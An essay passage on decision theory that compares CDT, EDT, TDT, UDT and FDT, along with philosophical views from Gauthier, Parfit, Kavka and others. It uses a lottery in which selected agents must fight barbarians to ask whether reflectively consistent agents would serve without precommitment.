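An agent would not need to be rewritten if its ordinary way of choosing already led it to serve. *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* claims that a reflectively consistent decision theory would lead it to do so. We can test this claim by comparing what the selected agent should do under different decision theories.

The agent can look for the best act now that it has lost the draw, or for the best policy given the beliefs it held before the draw. In either case, it can assume that the other agents will serve if selected whatever it does, or that they will do as it does because they are reasoning in the same way about the same situation. The table gives the agent's risk of death under each combination when *d* = 0.5.

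| | The others serve regardless | The others do as this agent does |
|---|---|---|
| **Best act after the draw** | serve 0.50, desert 0.015 | serve 0.50, desert 0.30 |
| **Best policy before the draw** | serve 0.10, desert 0.003 | serve 0.10, desert 0.30 |

At this level of danger, serving is safer only in the bottom right cell, where the agent both goes by its earlier beliefs and treats the others' choices as tied to its own.

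If *d* falls to 0.2, the risk of serving drops to 0.20 in the top row and 0.04 in the bottom row, while the figures for deserting stay the same. Serving is then the better choice in both cells on the right. In general, an agent that expects the others to do as it does will serve after the draw if *d* < *s*. To join the lottery before the draw, it needs only (*k/n*) × *d* < *s*, which holds in the running example even when *d* = 1.

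### Causal and evidential agents

A CDT agent considers only what its own act will cause, so it belongs in the top left cell and deserts when *d* = 0.5.

When *d* = 0.2, whether a CDT agent deserts depends on how many others it expects to desert. Each missing warrior adds 0.015 to the risk of everyone who is not fighting. If thirteen have gone, a fourteenth would face a risk of 0.21 by leaving and 0.20 by staying, so it stays. A group of CDT agents could therefore settle at thirteen deserters and seven warriors, with a 65 percent chance of defeat. Everyone would face a risk of about 0.2, although the lottery offered them 0.04.

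Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act the agent would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. A selected EDT agent treats its desertion as evidence that similar agents are deserting too. It therefore uses the top right cell, and serves when *d* = 0.2 but deserts when *d* = 0.5.

Yudkowsky rejected EDT because it confuses two kinds of link between an act and an outcome. In one of his examples, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 percent of chewers and 99 percent of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Chewing gum lowers the death rate in both groups, but most chewers carry the gene, so an EDT agent avoids gum because chewing would be evidence that it has the gene. Similarly, a faulty part might make some agents in the lottery run away. A sound agent doesn't repair that part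 in the others by staying at its post. Its choice is tied to theirs only if they decide by the same reasoning.

### Does timeless decision theory support the 2009 claim?

A TDT agent considers only links of that kind. If the other nineteen selected agents run the same computation as it does, it compares a world where all twenty serve with one where all twenty desert.

But TDT, as usually understood, also lets the agent update on its observations before it chooses. The selected agent knows that it has lost the draw, so it compares the 0.50 risk of fighting with the 0.30 risk of defeat and deserts. When *d* = 0.2, it serves, because fighting is then the smaller risk. On this reading, the theory Yudkowsky was developing in 2009 supports his claim about the lottery only when fighting is safer than surrender, so it does not cover agents that march calmly to certain death.

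The main results announced in Yudkowsky's 2010 paper do not settle the matter. A TDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, chews the gum in the chewing-gum problem, and cooperates with a similar agent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. But the agent in these cases does not learn anything before it chooses that sets its interests against the policy it would have chosen earlier.

TDT seems not to meet the paper's own standard for judging a decision theory. Yudkowsky calls a problem time-invariant if the outcome of an act doesn't depend on when the agent decided to take it. If an agent would pay to commit itself early in such a problem, he counts the agent as dynamically inconsistent. The lottery is time-invariant if the others can predict what an agent will do when selected, whether it has bound itself or will decide on the spot. When *d* = 0.5, a TDT agent that foresaw its own desertion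 would want to rewrite itself before the draw, so TDT would be reflectively inconsistent by Yudkowsky's definition.

*Bayesians vs. Barbarians* contains two arguments that support different conclusions. The first is that if soldiers decide to run away, they have in effect decided that the barbarians will win. This gives the selected agent a reason to serve only if defeat is worse for it than fighting. The second is the advice to "do that which you would precommit to do". An agent that follows this advice decides using the beliefs it held before the draw, and serves even when *d* = 1. The bracketed claim about the lottery depends on the second argument.

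### What updateless decision theory adds

Wei Dai turned a similar principle into a decision procedure later in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He imagined an AI as a program that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that calls the AI's program at various points. For each possible output, the AI works out how the larger program would run if every call with that input returned that output, then picks the output with the best expected result.

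If all hundred agents run the same program, the selected agent can reason as follows:

1. Its input is "you have been selected", and it can return "serve" or "desert".
2. In every possible draw, twenty agents receive this input. In a fifth of the draws, this agent is one of them.
3. If the output is "serve", the agent fights in a fifth of the draws, at a risk of 0.5, and twenty others protect it in the rest. Its total risk is 0.10.
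4. If the output is "desert", nobody fights in any draw, and its risk is 0.30.
5. It returns "serve".

The agent knows that it has lost, but it keeps the other draws in the calculation. An ordinary Bayesian would set their probability to zero and scale up the rest. In Dai's design, the agent can ignore a possible world only if its output makes no difference there. Here its output makes a great difference in the worlds where it stays at home.

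UDT agents can still learn from experience. Dai gave the example of an AI that has to predict whether each ball drawn from an urn will be red, where the urn starts with five red balls and five white ones. The best policy is to set the probability of red to the share of red balls left in the urn, as an updating agent would. Similarly, a UDT warrior that sees the enemy on the left will turn left, because "turn towards the enemy" was already the best policy. A UDT agent acts differently from an updating agent only when its response to one observation affects how well it does in worlds where it observes something else.

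The 2009 version chose the output for each input separately. Dai revised it in 2010 to choose a whole policy, after finding a case where this matters. In that case, two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, each pick A or B, and each gets ten dollars if their picks differ. An agent that considers only the input "you are number 1" has no reason to prefer either letter, but one that chooses a policy can settle on "A if number 1, B if number 2".

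Dai's procedure relies on an assumed "mathematical intuition" to estimate how outputs affect programs too complicated to run, and he called how to handle such uncertainty an open problem. He also assumed that somebody could translate the AI's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

For a UDT agent to serve, the others' behaviour must also depend on its own. Suppose some of the hundred agents share its reasoning and the rest will serve regardless. If a fraction *f* of the group deserts when selected, the expected chance of defeat is *f*, so everyone faces a risk of 0.3*f*. Serving has a risk of 0.10, so it is better only if *f* is above a third. A UDT agent that shares its reasoning with at most twenty others will desert, because it can rely on the rest to fight.

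A commenter under Dai's post gave an example in which two people each design an AI, and the AIs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. Selfish designers would want their AIs to defect, even if that meant adding an exception to an otherwise cooperative theory. The commenter suggested a rule that would need no exceptions, under which an AI returns whatever its creator would have wanted for the input it receives. Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory. In the lottery, an AI with this rule would serve if one designer had built the whole group, but it would desert if a hundred selfish designers had built one AI each and nobody could inspect the code.

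### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT in 2017 as a theory that philosophers could compare directly with CDT and EDT. When *d* = 0.5, an FDT agent that has lost the draw will serve or desert depending on whether it compares the two options using its beliefs from before the draw or its current ones.

A passage that William MacAskill (2019) quotes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* suggests that an agent following the theory chooses as if the draw had not yet happened. The agent picks the act with the best expected result, "even if that means imagining worlds in which her observations were different". This fits how the agent acts in a variant of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. It can see a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other, but takes only the million, because agents that would take both rarely find the million there. An agent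 that reasons this way after losing the draw will serve at any *d* for which the lottery was worth joining.

In comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski described FDT as an umbrella term for several theories, deliberately vague about details. He thought UDT was a clearer example of what they have in common, and mostly did not endorse the claim that FDT does better where the two disagree. FDT therefore adds little to UDT's answer on the lottery. Its main contribution was to introduce that answer to academic philosophers, some of whom had been arguing about a similar question for decades.

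### Does a good disposition make the act rational?

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to adopt. He compared straightforward maximisers, who always choose the act with the best prospects for themselves, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return. If people can judge one another's dispositions well enough, constrained maximisers do better, because others will make agreements with them.

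How well they have to judge depends on the stakes. Suppose that being exploited is worth 0, mutual defection 1/3, mutual cooperation 2/3 and exploiting someone else 1, and that half the population are constrained maximisers. The disposition is then advantageous if two constrained maximisers are more than three times as likely to recognise each other as one of them is to be exploited by a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier concluded that in such conditions it is rational both to adopt the disposition and to perform the cooperative acts it leads to.

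Gauthier narrowed this view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). A person should carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves her at least as well off as if she had never made it. So she should keep a mutually profitable promise but need not carry out a failed threat. The selected agent's position depends on the same comparison as under TDT. If *d* = 0.2, it is better off fighting than it would have been without the lottery. If *d* = 0.5, it is worse off, and on Gauthier's later view it has no reason to serve.

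In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen's resolute chooser judges each later act by whether it fits the plan the chooser has adopted. The chooser therefore doesn't have to spend resources on precommitment. But McClennen also saw a plan as a kind of cooperation between a person's earlier and later selves, and that comparison works best when every self gains. After the draw, a warrior facing a 0.5 risk of death can point out that its earlier self got the good prospects and left it to face the danger.

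Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, from *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), goes furthest. It recommends that agents do what they would have bound themselves to do, judging by their initial beliefs. The selected agent would have bound itself to serve, so it should serve even if *d* = 1. Yudkowsky's 2009 post gives very similar advice, though Meacham reached his view within academic philosophy.

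Derek Parfit took the opposite side in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly but wildly irrational, so threats no longer influence him and the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but that does not make his actions under its influence rational. Parfit called this "rational irrationality". On this view, an agent in the lottery can be rational to rewrite itself and then irrational to serve. An agent that had not rewritten itself would have no reason to serve.

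David Lewis gave a similar answer in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) to people who asked why two-boxers in Newcomb's problem were not rich. He replied that the riches were reserved for the irrational, and that the Predictor had never given two-boxers a chance to choose the million. On this view, the lottery protects agents with an irrational disposition, and a sensible agent may acquire that disposition to get the protection. Yudkowsky rejected the idea that a rule can be good while the act it requires is bad.

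Defenders of CDT can add that an agent may favor a plan and later reject one of its steps, even when it learns nothing in between. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An agent plays Newcomb's problem with an empty transparent box and an opaque box that holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. The agent then bets on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

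On Schwarz's version of CDT, the agent takes one box and then bets on "right". Yet taking both boxes and betting on "wrong" would have paid $50 more, whatever the prediction was. Schwarz replies that the agent never controls both choices at once. By the same reasoning, a selected agent can see that "serve if selected" was the best policy and still deny that it is choosing a policy now.

### The toxin puzzle

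Gregory Kavka described a simpler case in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind once you have it. But you may not arrange outside incentives, such as paying somebody to punish you if you fail to drink, or have yourself hypnotised.

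A million dollars is worth a day's illness, so it seems that you should form the intention to drink. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will not change that, so you will have every reason not to drink. If you can foresee this tonight, it is hard to see how you can intend to drink. Kavka concluded that people cannot form intentions at will, because an intention to act depends on reasons for the act itself, and here the only reason is a reward for intending.

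The selected agent is in a similar position. The others went ahead because they expected it to serve, and by the time it has to, they can no longer change their minds. It would like to have been the kind of agent that serves, but it now gains nothing by being one. Gauthier's constrained maximiser and McClennen's resolute chooser would drink the toxin. Parfit would say that drinking it is irrational, even though it was rational to become someone who drinks it.

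An important difference is that you learn nothing between midnight and the afternoon that makes the plan worse for you than you expected. If you drink, you are ill for a day but a million dollars richer, which is much better than if the billionaire had never called. A warrior facing a 0.5 risk, by contrast, is worse off than if the group had surrendered, and the benefits of the policy went to the agents that drew the other lot. An argument that persuades you to drink because you gain overall may therefore fail to persuade the warrior.

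The warrior has the better case in another respect, because staying at its post protects the civilians, while drinking the toxin helps nobody. A warrior that cares somewhat about other people may serve for that reason alone, but concern for others gives no reason to drink the toxin. The two cases also differ in what agents may do beforehand. Kavka ruled out hypnosis and outside incentives because they would make the puzzle easy, and rewriting code would have the same effect. His rules leave the agent with only its way of choosing, which is the situation Yudkowsky's second claim is about.

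### Death for the sake of a good policy

MacAskill's main objection to FDT is a case he calls Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted you would take the right one. She left a note saying she had predicted this. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

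An FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death. It reasons that if its decision function returned "left", the simulation would have returned "left" too, and there would almost certainly have been no bomb. The policy of taking the left box saves $100 in nearly every case and kills the agent once in a trillion trillion, so it is the better policy unless the agent values its life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. But the agent can see the bomb, so taking the left box violates a principle MacAskill proposes, called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who knows for certain what each act will bring should choose the act that brings it the most.

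Demski replied that the objection is like a gambler's complaint after losing a bet at excellent odds. In the case as stated, agents that take the left box hardly ever meet a bomb. He thought that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind how agents come to face it, and should judge a policy by how it does across all the situations that process would produce. MacAskill did not accept this standard. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado to hummus, but have since tasted both and found you prefer hummus. He argued that if your choice is judged by your earlier beliefs, you should order avocado. Demski answered that the best policy by those beliefs was always "order whichever you turn out to like".

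His answer deals with the sandwich, but Bomb still requires you to die for the sake of possibilities you know did not happen. The lottery requires something similar when *d* = 1. A selected agent that serves will certainly die, while one that deserts has a 98.5 percent chance of living. A selected agent could therefore reject serving under a version of Guaranteed Payoffs that allows for near certainty.

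The updateless answer is easier to accept in the lottery than in Bomb, for two reasons. First, the draw actually happened and everyone knew the odds, so we don't have to invent an earlier situation from which to judge the policy. Second, eighty actual civilians depend on the warriors, whereas the policy in Bomb benefits only versions of you that don't exist. Neither reason matters much to an agent that cares only about its own survival.

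In another discussion under MacAskill's essay, one commenter observed that UDT ranks whole histories of the world and has no place for a preference about which person in them is "me". If the predictor's simulation also saw a bomb, you cannot be sure whether you are the simulation or the real person. A selfish person would take the right box, since only the real person has a life to lose. UDT cannot express this kind of selfishness, because it makes an agent care equally about its copies. Another participant replied that the selfish person would have wanted to commit to the left box before looking. The first commenter agreed, but didn't know how to respond if the person said they had made no such commitment.

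In the lottery, an agent with a serial number avoids part of this difficulty. "Agent 37 survives" is a fact about the world's history, and agent 37 can want it both before and after the draw. A hundred identical agents without numbers would each have to want something like "I survive", and once the draw had singled out one of them, that agent could give the selfish person's answer.

### Which agents do better?

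In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz explained why he had not recommended the FDT paper for publication as it stood, and why he thought the theory wrong. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, and you will never be in such a position again. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because blackmailers rarely target people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

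Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we measure success. If a CDT agent and an FDT agent both face the blackmailer, the CDT agent loses a dollar and the FDT agent is ruined. The FDT agent does better only if we also count how rarely anybody blackmails it. A reader argues that this is the right way to count, since the cases where FDT does worse are unlikely. Schwarz answers that a theory should give good results across a wide range of problems, no matter how the agent came to face them.

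The two measures give different results for the lottery. Among agents that have just lost the draw, a deserter is safer than a warrior, but if we compare two communities from the beginning, the one whose members serve is safer. Selection is too common to ignore, since each draw selects a fifth of the agents.

Schwarz also describes a case in which looking at the whole population does not help FDT. A man knows that having children will make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so an FDT agent has children and is miserable. A CDT agent takes its existence as settled, has no children, and has a better life. The output of the decision function affects the man through his father's choice, which he can no longer influence.

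To build a successful agent, Schwarz would keep CDT and make the agent care about others. A person with enough pride will refuse blackmail, and one who cares about her partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma will cooperate, without any change in decision theory. A CDT agent that cared enough about the civilians would also serve. But making the agent care changes what it wants, so this does not show that a selfish agent with the right decision theory would serve.

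Both critics think FDT is also unclear. To evaluate "desert", an agent that in fact serves has to imagine a mathematical function returning a value it doesn't return. By ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so Schwarz asks how the agent can work out what would happen. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines are running the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and vice versa. The two calculators do the same sum if the sign means "positive" in that country, but different sums if it means "negative".

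Demski conceded that nobody had a satisfactory account of such suppositions, but argued that CDT faces a similar problem, since it also needs somebody to supply a situation's causal structure. In the lottery, the difficulty matters most for agents that only guess that they think alike. Agents that can prove from one another's code how each will behave don't have to decide whether they are all running the same function.

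### Keeping faith with an earlier self

Some of this dispute may be about the word "rational". MacAskill suggests using CDT to evaluate dispositions and acts separately, so it can be right to become someone who cooperates even though each act of cooperation is a mistake. On his account, the selected agent has a good disposition but acts irrationally when it serves.

In July 2026, a writer sympathetic to FDT proposed leaving the question of which choice is rational to decision theory, and having a separate "commitment theory" study what an agent should commit itself to. The central idea of commitment theory is that an agent should commit, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. A selected agent that has made this commitment doesn't need to believe that serving is in its interest, or that it can influence draws that never happened. It serves because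 deserting would betray its earlier self. In Bomb, the same loyalty leads it to take the left box, even though it is terrified and knows the right one would save its life.

This makes the behaviour easier to understand, because people sometimes keep a burdensome promise without thinking they will benefit. It also explains why the two camps can agree about every calculation and still disagree about the verdict. But the 2009 claim was that the selected agent would serve without any special act beforehand, and the general commitment is such an act. An agent that never made the commitment has no past promise to honour, and one that first considers it after losing the draw has no selfish reason to make it. Meacham and the UDT agent don't need the promise, because they ask only what the earlier self *would have* chosen, but they have to explain why a choice the earlier self never made should bind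 the agent now.

### Consistent agents that would not serve

Even if we accept UDT, a reflectively consistent agent might not serve, because reflective consistency places no limit on what an agent believes or wants.

A UDT agent may believe, before the draw, that only twenty of the hundred agents reason as it does and that the rest will serve regardless. It estimates that deserting carries a risk of 0.06 and serving a risk of 0.10, so it deserts and is content with its decision theory. A second agent is convinced that it has a 70 percent chance of selection because somebody has rigged the draw. It puts the risk of the lottery at 0.35, so it prefers surrender, and it is just as consistent. A third agent hopes that the barbarians will win. It joins the scheme, deserts when it can do the most damage, and sees no reason to change.

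An agent can also pass the test out of pride. Yudkowsky mentions Isaac Asimov's remark that he would take only the thousand-dollar box in Newcomb's problem. He then imagines a CDT agent so attached to its way of thinking that no reward could persuade it to change. Such an agent never wishes for another theory, so it is reflectively consistent, but "only trivially so". If selected, it would desert, and it would not regret having been unable to join the lottery.

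Before a group lets an agent into the draw without rewriting it, the inspectors therefore have to find out what the agent believes about the others, how likely it thought it was to be selected, and who it wants to win. An agent can be fully satisfied with its decision theory whatever the answers are.

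## Where precommitment stops working

The agents in the running example hear about the lottery in advance, cannot foresee its result, and understand the dangers they face. The barbarians attack no matter what the agents do. If any of these conditions fails, precommitment becomes harder to use and justify.

### A draw that has already taken place

Suppose an organiser held the draw last night, before agent 37 had heard of it. The organiser had studied every agent's code and would have cancelled the draw if it had expected anyone to refuse. This morning the organiser tells agent 37 that it has lost. It is too late for the agent to bind itself before the draw.

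Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, described a similar predicament with money. Omega, a being that never lies and can predict what you would do, says that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet Omega again. Judged from before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

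0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

while being someone who refuses is worth nothing. Now that the coin has landed, paying just costs you $100. Had you known about the game, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused to pay. Nesov ruled this out by having you learn of the game only after the toss.

A CDT agent refuses to pay. It can prepare for future games by rewriting itself, but whether the code it chooses pays will depend on when Omega examined the agent. Suppose it rewrites itself at noon on Monday. If Omega examines the agent on Monday afternoon to make its prediction, the new code will affect that prediction, so the agent chooses code that pays. If Omega examined it on Monday morning, the new code can't affect the prediction and so can't earn the $10,000. The agent therefore chooses code that refuses, even if Omega does not toss the coin until Tuesday. It also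 chooses code that refuses in any game where it already knows at noon that the coin came up tails.

The same cut-off applies in the lottery. Suppose the others inspect a CDT agent at ten, it rewrites itself at noon, and the draw is at two. By noon the others have decided whether to go ahead. If they are going ahead, code that deserts gives the agent a risk of 0.003, compared with 0.10 for code that serves. The successor will therefore desert in any lottery that relies on an inspection of the old code, but will serve in lotteries that rely on later inspections. An updateless agent serves in both cases, even when it can no longer influence the inspectors, as long as their decision depended on how it chooses.

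A commenter under Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) saw two problems with the obvious remedy for a CDT agent, which is to rewrite itself early. The agent may not have existed early enough to influence everything that matters, and it would have to plan its response to every possible future event in advance.

Defenders of paying sometimes use a symmetrical version of the game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. Someone who pays on both results always ends up $9,900 richer, while someone who always refuses gets nothing, so the argument for paying doesn't depend on winnings from a toss that never happened. But this doesn't settle the original case, where a person who pays on tails is $100 poorer.

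One reader of Nesov's post objected that some other being might reward people for refusing. This being, No-mega, gives $10,000 to anyone who would have turned Omega down. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. Paying is then the better policy only if 4,950 × (1 − *p*) is more than 10,000 × *p*, so *p* must be below about a third. Once you meet Omega, you know which being you face, but an updateless agent still uses the *p* it would have assigned beforehand.

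Other readers replaced the $100 that Omega asks for with fifteen murders. One reply was that, in that case, you are more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. Agent 37 has a similar reason for doubt, because an organiser that wanted to get rid of it could invent a draw. The limits are the same as for a leaked list of names. At *d* = 0.5, an updateless agent should serve only if, judged beforehand, an invented draw was less likely than an honest one. If warriors are certain to die, the chance of an invented draw has to be below one in eight.

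### A draw that is a mathematical fact

Suppose next that the group splits into five squads of twenty and lets the millionth digit of pi decide which squad serves. A 0 or 1 selects the first squad, a 2 or 3 the second, and so on. An agent that cannot calculate the digit can treat this as a fair draw. But agent 37 can calculate it, and learns before binding itself that its squad must serve.

If only agent 37 can calculate the digit, it might plan to join when its squad is safe and refuse when it is not. With conditional commitments, refusing leaves it with the 0.30 risk from surrender, so the plan's total risk is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. Even by the beliefs the agent held before the calculation, that is better than the 0.10 risk from joining whatever the digit is. But if every agent can calculate the digit and follows this plan, twenty will refuse whatever the result, and everyone will face a risk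 of 0.30. Inspectors who can read agent 37's code will also reject the plan. In either case, an updateless agent would want to serve even after learning the digit.

The digit raises a difficulty that a coin toss does not, because the digit could not have been different.

Dai's problem raises the same difficulty. You are an agent that wants only to make paperclips. Omega tells you that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and you verify this. Because the digit is odd, Omega has given you control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given control to an agent that wants only staples, and the universe could have produced either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple maker now asks you to hand over control. It argues that you would have agreed to swap before you knew the digit, because swapping would have given you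 an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰.

If the staple maker is right, you have to act as though you didn't know something you have checked. Dai asked how far this should go, and whether you should also honour a deal you would have made before knowing that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staple maker is wrong, it is hard to see why you should have accepted the swap even before you knew the digit. Dai saw a practical version of this problem when two people build an AI together and disagree about its goals. They can fix the weight each person's goals get now, while they know little about what the AI will be able to do, or let the AI set the weights once it knows more.

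One commenter at first thought you should keep control, because both agents know the digit and the staple maker has nothing to offer in return. Dai replied that if Omega had explained the game before you could calculate the digit, you would have wanted to rewrite yourself as an agent that hands over control. The commenter ended up unsure how to make such decisions at all, and Dai was similarly unsure.

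Another participant tried to settle the matter by treating precommitment as writing a successor. In this version, an AI has to write a program to play Nesov's game, with the digit of pi in place of the coin. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. Writing a program that pays when Omega asks is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi should therefore write a program that pays, even though the program will be able to prove that it has lost.

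*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) points out that this is odd from the program's position, since it has to pay because of something as certain as 2 + 2 = 4. To behave this way, an agent needs two things that it doesn't need with a coin toss.

The agent has to keep using probabilities that it knows are out of date. Forgetting the digit might not be an option, since the agent may need it for something else. It would then have to choose its policy by its old probabilities and use its current knowledge for everything else. The old probabilities also break the rule that if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The axioms of arithmetic imply the value of the digit, so an agent that is certain of the axioms cannot consistently assign a probability of one half to the digit being odd.

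The agent also needs an account of what would have happened if arithmetic had been different. If the digit is odd, Omega's reward depends on what the agent would do after checking the digit and finding it even, though no correct calculation would find it even. Both "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses" are then true, since anything follows from a falsehood. A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* proposed that Omega go by whichever statement has the shorter proof. One may have a short proof that uses only the agent's code, while the other requires a long calculation of pi. Another participant objected that if the digit were easy to calculate, an agent willing to pay might lose the reward for reasons unrelated to its willingness.

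In 2013, participants in a workshop at MIRI, an AI research institute in California, worked on a variant of Dai's problem. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* reports that after several failed attempts they found an idea that seemed to work.

The hundred agents can avoid the difficulty by adding a physical draw. They can agree to use the millionth digit, then draw lots to decide which squad each digit selects. Agent 37 gains nothing by calculating the digit before the lots are drawn, and some outcomes of the draw again leave it at home.

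### How far back to go

An updateless agent needs a starting set of beliefs by which to judge its policies. In the lottery, the obvious choice is the agent's beliefs just before the draw. But almost any fact about an agent can be described as the result of an earlier lottery. A strong agent could have been weak, and before it knew which it was, it would have agreed that only the strong should fight. By this reasoning, it should volunteer to fight even though no draw took place.

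The barbarians can use the same argument. Suppose there are 900 of them, and beating them would kill 200 of them and, on average, 10 of the hundred agents. Surrender would kill 30 agents and no barbarians. Someone who did not know which of the thousand individuals they were would face a 0.21 risk of death if the agents fought and a 0.03 risk if the agents surrendered. An updateless agent reasoning from that starting point should surrender, even though surrender triples the risk to everyone on its side.

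One answer is to start from the beliefs the agent had when it adopted its decision theory, or those its builder had when writing its code. The agent then treats whatever was known at that point as settled. If the builder knew that agent 37 would live among the defenders, the agent doesn't have to consider what it would have wanted as a barbarian. A similar point came up in the discussion of logical coins. If the "coin" were as simple as whether 1 equals 1, even a CDT agent would have worked out the answer before it could commit, so it is not clear that an updateless agent should pay either. The drawback of this answer is that two agents with the same decision theory and the same current knowledge may act differently because one was built a week earlier.

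Meacham's cohesive decision theory does not depend on a date, because it judges plans by the beliefs a reasonable agent would have before any evidence. But then it is hard to say why the agent should treat its strength, or the side it was born on, as already known. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, objects that no earlier version of him ever waited to learn whether he would exist. He also suspects that people mistake intentions for commitments. If they could still have decided otherwise, they did not get the benefits of being bound. On his view, an agent should choose by what it believes and wants now, and needs no starting point in the past.

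Demski suggests asking how an agent could come to believe that it faces such a choice. Omega's offer is most persuasive if Omega has made many similar offers and kept its word, because the agent can then see its choice as one of a series. He also finds the case for paying stronger when the draw uses a digit far along in pi than when it uses one of the first few. This gives the agent a reason to ignore some facts and not others, but only by degree, with no clear cut-off.

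Even an agent that always decides from its original beliefs can end up paying too much. In Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Omega returns a week after the first payment and asks for another $100 on the basis of the same coin toss. The agent's original beliefs still give heads and tails equal weight, so the calculation is the same and it should pay again.

In the lottery, this would mean sending the same losers to every war. Suppose the survivors among the original twenty are always enough to hold the enemy off, and each has a 0.5 risk of dying in each war. A warrior's chance of surviving ten wars is less than one in a thousand. Judged before the draw, however, an agent's overall risk is still slightly below 0.20, because it had an 80 percent chance of never having to fight. That is better than the 0.30 risk from surrender, so an updateless warrior keeps going to war for as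 long as it lives. Demski uses the repeated game to defend a version of updatelessness in which an agent may revise its starting beliefs.

### Situations that nobody foresaw

Updateless agents can respond to news. If they knew that the barbarians might treat prisoners well, they could bind themselves to "serve if selected, unless we learn that the barbarians are mild". But if the agents never thought of this possibility, they would not have given it a probability or written a rule for it.

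*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) distinguishes two ways to handle such a discovery. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. An *open-minded* agent works out what probability it should have given the possibility at the start, had it thought of it. Without treating everything it has learned since as settled, it then follows the policy that would have been best by those revised starting beliefs, as far as its past actions still allow.

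Their example is Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Alice loses 1 if she swerves while the other driver goes straight, and 10 if they crash. The other driver can predict what she will do. A normal driver swerves if he expects her to go straight whatever he does, so she loses nothing against him by never swerving. But a crazy driver always goes straight. If Alice thinks the other driver is crazy with probability *c*, she loses 10*c* on average by never swerving, and 1 if her policy is to swerve when the other driver goes straight. She should therefore plan to swerve if *c* is above 0.1.

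Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy drivers and has committed to going straight. The possibility occurs to her only when she sees the other car coming straight at her. If she is closed-minded, she keeps going and may crash. If she is open-minded and decides she should have given crazy drivers a probability of one half, she swerves. But a normal driver who foresees this can go straight on purpose to make her think of crazy drivers. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always follow the policy that is best by the agent's revised beliefs and also prevent this kind of exploitation. They prefer to follow the best policy and accept that others will sometimes exploit the agent.

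The barbarians could use the same trick by dropping leaflets that promise to treat prisoners well. Suppose mild barbarians would kill only 5 percent of the agents after a surrender, harsh ones would kill 30 percent, and both would drop leaflets. The leaflets are then no evidence of mildness, but they make the agents consider it. If the agents decide that they should have given mildness a probability *m*, surrender carries a risk of death of 0.30 − 0.25*m*, which is below the lottery's 0.10 only if *m* is above 0.8. Open-minded warriors keep fighting unless their *m* is that high, in which case harsh barbarians can beat them just by dropping leaflets. Closed-minded warriors can't be tricked like this, but they will also fight mild barbarians, even though surrender would be safer for everyone.

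An agent's starting beliefs may also be wrong even if it has thought of every possibility. In a comment under Demski's post, one of the three researchers explained that their proposal also lets an agent revise its starting beliefs after reflecting on how to choose them. This makes it harder to verify that a warrior will serve, because it may decide on the morning of the battle that its old beliefs were unreasonable. The inspectors would have to check its principles for revising its beliefs as well as its rule for acting on them.

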